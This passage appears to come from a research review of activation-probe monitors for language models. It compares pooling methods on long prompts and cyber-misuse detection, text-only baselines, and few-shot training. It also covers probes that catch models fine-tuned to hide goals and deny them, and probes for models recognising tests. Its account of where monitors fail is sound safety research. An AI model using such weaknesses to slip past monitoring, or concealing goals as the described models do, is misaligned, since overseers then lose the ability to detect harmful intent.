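The mean-pooled and max-pooled probes have the same number of weights and no hidden layers, but they can't compute the same functions. Suppose one token's activation is a bit a and another's is a bit b. A mean-pooled probe depends only on a + b, so like any linear probe on two bits it can't compute a XOR b. Now add two max-pooled scores, one with weight 1 and one with weight −1:

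max(a, b) + max(−a, −b) = max(a, b) − min(a, b) = a XOR b

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines covariance pooling alongside mean and attention pooling. Covariance pooling records how pairs of activations vary together across the text, so a linear readout of it is a quadratic function of the activations, like Lee and Kondor's degree-2 probes. Such a readout can compute XOR across tokens with only two weights, even if the network never compared those tokens. Counting the probe's layers or parameters would not show this.

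Other monitors carry a memory from token to token. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a recurrent probe with about 350,000 parameters. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out agent transcripts, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. The probe's memory can link a clue in an early message to one in a later message, so the probe may do some of the reasoning itself.

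### Long prompts and conversations

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared pooling methods for probes that used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and a few conversations, then tested them on very long prompts, which they made by adding a short request to a large amount of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

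The table gives the percentage of attacks each probe missed and the percentage of harmless texts it flagged. The harmless conversations were about cybersecurity, which makes them easy to mistake for attacks. "MultiMax" adds up several max-pooled scores. Every probe except the two linear ones first passes each token through a small MLP.

| Probe | Long: missed | Long: false alarms | Conversations: missed | Conversations: false alarms |
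|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |

The rates of missed attacks and false alarms add up to 100% for a classifier that ignores its input. On long prompts, they add up to 99.6% for the mean-pooled linear probe, which is barely better than chance. They add up to 15.3% for the second linear probe, which differed only in its pooling at test time. On conversations, the change in pooling mostly replaced missed attacks with false alarms.

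Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the other tokens outweigh those of the attack. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. The mean is 1.2 in a prompt of 100 tokens but almost −1 in one of 900,000. Weighting the tokens by attention helps only up to a certain prompt length. If each attack token counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one, the 20 tokens get 97% of the total weight in the short prompt and 0.3% in the long one. Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution, but longer prompts give harmless text more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

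The attention probe's failure came from its training data. The same architecture missed only 1.3% of long attacks after training on long prompts, though that training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues chose the last probe in the table for further tests. It averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, and it was nearly as accurate without any long training prompts.

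Two details weaken the comparison. The false-alarm rates for conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test included only 61 harmless conversations. The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. On a set of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.95. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. On those datasets, whose training and test texts were similar, plain attention did as well as any other method.

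More flexible pooling does not always help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention pooling did consistently worse than a mean-pooled linear probe, and suggests that examples of the rarer class gave it too little evidence to learn which tokens matter. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. The researchers had fitted the directions only to each text's last token, and the result shows that such directions do not carry over to every token. They did not test whether max pooling is worse for a probe trained with it.

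### Learning from a handful of examples

Companies may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour and only a few of the behaviour they fear. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests 13 probes in this situation. One is an attention probe. The other 12 combine four ways of pooling with three kinds of probe: linear probes, linear probes on sparse autoencoder features, and cosine probes, which compare a text with the average of each class.

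The researchers trained the probes to detect spam in emails and dishonest answers from a chat model. For each number of positive examples, they compared using an equal number of negatives with using a much larger number (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty). The table shows what the extra negatives added, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives a probe catches when it flags 1% of negatives.

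| Positive examples | Email spam: AUROC | Email spam: recall | Dishonesty: AUROC | Dishonesty: recall | Text-message spam: AUROC | Text-message spam: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.007 | +0.041 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The last two columns show the email probes applied to text messages, a new kind of input, where the extra negatives lowered recall. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model raised AUROC by 0.026 on email spam, about as much as doubling them with real examples. When Tyagi and Heimersheim added 10 to 20 times as many synthetic examples, the autoencoder probes kept improving, the linear probes levelled off and the cosine probes got much worse, perhaps because repetitive examples shifted the class average.

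These experiments measure something close to ε sample complexity in practice, but they fix the number of examples and measure the score, rather than fixing the score and counting the examples needed. They also used only emails that the model could classify correctly when asked. The results therefore show how quickly a probe learns a distinction that the model can already express, and a feature that the model can't report might take many more examples.

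### Recovering the label from the text alone

A monitor may score well for reasons that have little to do with the network. Harmful and harmless prompts often use different words, so a classifier that uses only the text might do just as well. Running such a classifier on the same data controls for features that are recoverable without the network.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on seven language models detected malicious prompts with over 98% accuracy. A simple classifier based on word counts also usually scored above 95%. The probes' accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on malicious prompts from other datasets. When the researchers replaced harmful content with harmless content, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of the prompts. Rephrasing the harmless versions removed most of these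 false alarms, so the probes had relied heavily on the style of the requests.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used a harder test. In the XSTest prompts, alarming words appear in both classes, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos trained linear probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model ("distilled"), and the other was the developer's chat version. A second test set, OR-Bench, was never used in training. The AUROCs were:

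| Base model | XSTest: base | XSTest: distilled | XSTest: chat | OR-Bench: base | OR-Bench: distilled | OR-Bench: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.851 |

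The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, scored 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench. The base models' probes beat it by at least 0.15 on XSTest but by as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench. These probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not.

The probe's lead over the text classifier depends on the classifier as well as the network. A perfect classifier would need only the text, so the lead measures how much easier the label is to decode linearly from the network's activations than from counts of letters.

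Thresholds transferred much worse than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Poor threshold transfer may also explain some of the collapse in accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported, because accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall to zero while the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) built a stronger control by letting the same model reread the conversation. Their monitors, small sets of trainable weights added to the model, predicted whether a user's hint had changed its answer. Across four models, monitors on the original run had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and monitors on a replay with altered formatting or an added instruction came within about 0.014 of those scores. A capable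 reader of the transcript could therefore achieve almost all of the score without the activations that produced the answer.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models fine-tuned to pursue hidden goals and deny having them. Two models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other, so the text alone couldn't distinguish them. A probe trained only on other kinds of falsehood separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across all eight models, however, the models' own probabilities of admitting the lie when asked did about as well as the probe (a median of 0.913 against 0.908).

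### Why a rotated direction can still work

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17° to 35° between Tsatsos's base models and their successors, but the probes lost almost no accuracy. Under distillation, 38 control directions for labels unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts.

If the two classes were round clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° it would keep 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The real probes kept 88% to 98% on the distilled models. A stable score therefore shows that the old weights can still detect the feature, but it is weak evidence that the network encodes the feature the same way.

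### Directions that depend on the prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually build such a probe by subtracting the average activations on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six descriptions of ordinary use and six announcements of a test, then paired them in all 36 ways around the same tasks.

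Directions built from different tasks with the same pair of descriptions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. Whether larger models appeared more or less aware of tests also depended on the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the score rose with size for 21 pairs and fell for 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

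Noël then ran two randomised controls. The first adapts the label-shuffling idea to a direction built from n matched pairs of prompts, with activations aᵢ and bᵢ:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

In the first control, each sᵢ is randomly 1 or −1, so d no longer distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The second control replaces the direction with random vectors that change from layer to layer about as smoothly as the real ones. On Noël's own directions, the real score was below the first control's average in three of seven models and below the second control's average in six.

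The first control, using directions from an earlier study by Manek, reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5, above or below, at any layer, so chance alone makes it positive. Another is that the "test" examples were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993, so any direction that responds to the format will score well. Noël estimates that reliably ranking the models would take about nine pairs of descriptions, even if the true differences between models are as large as the published ones.
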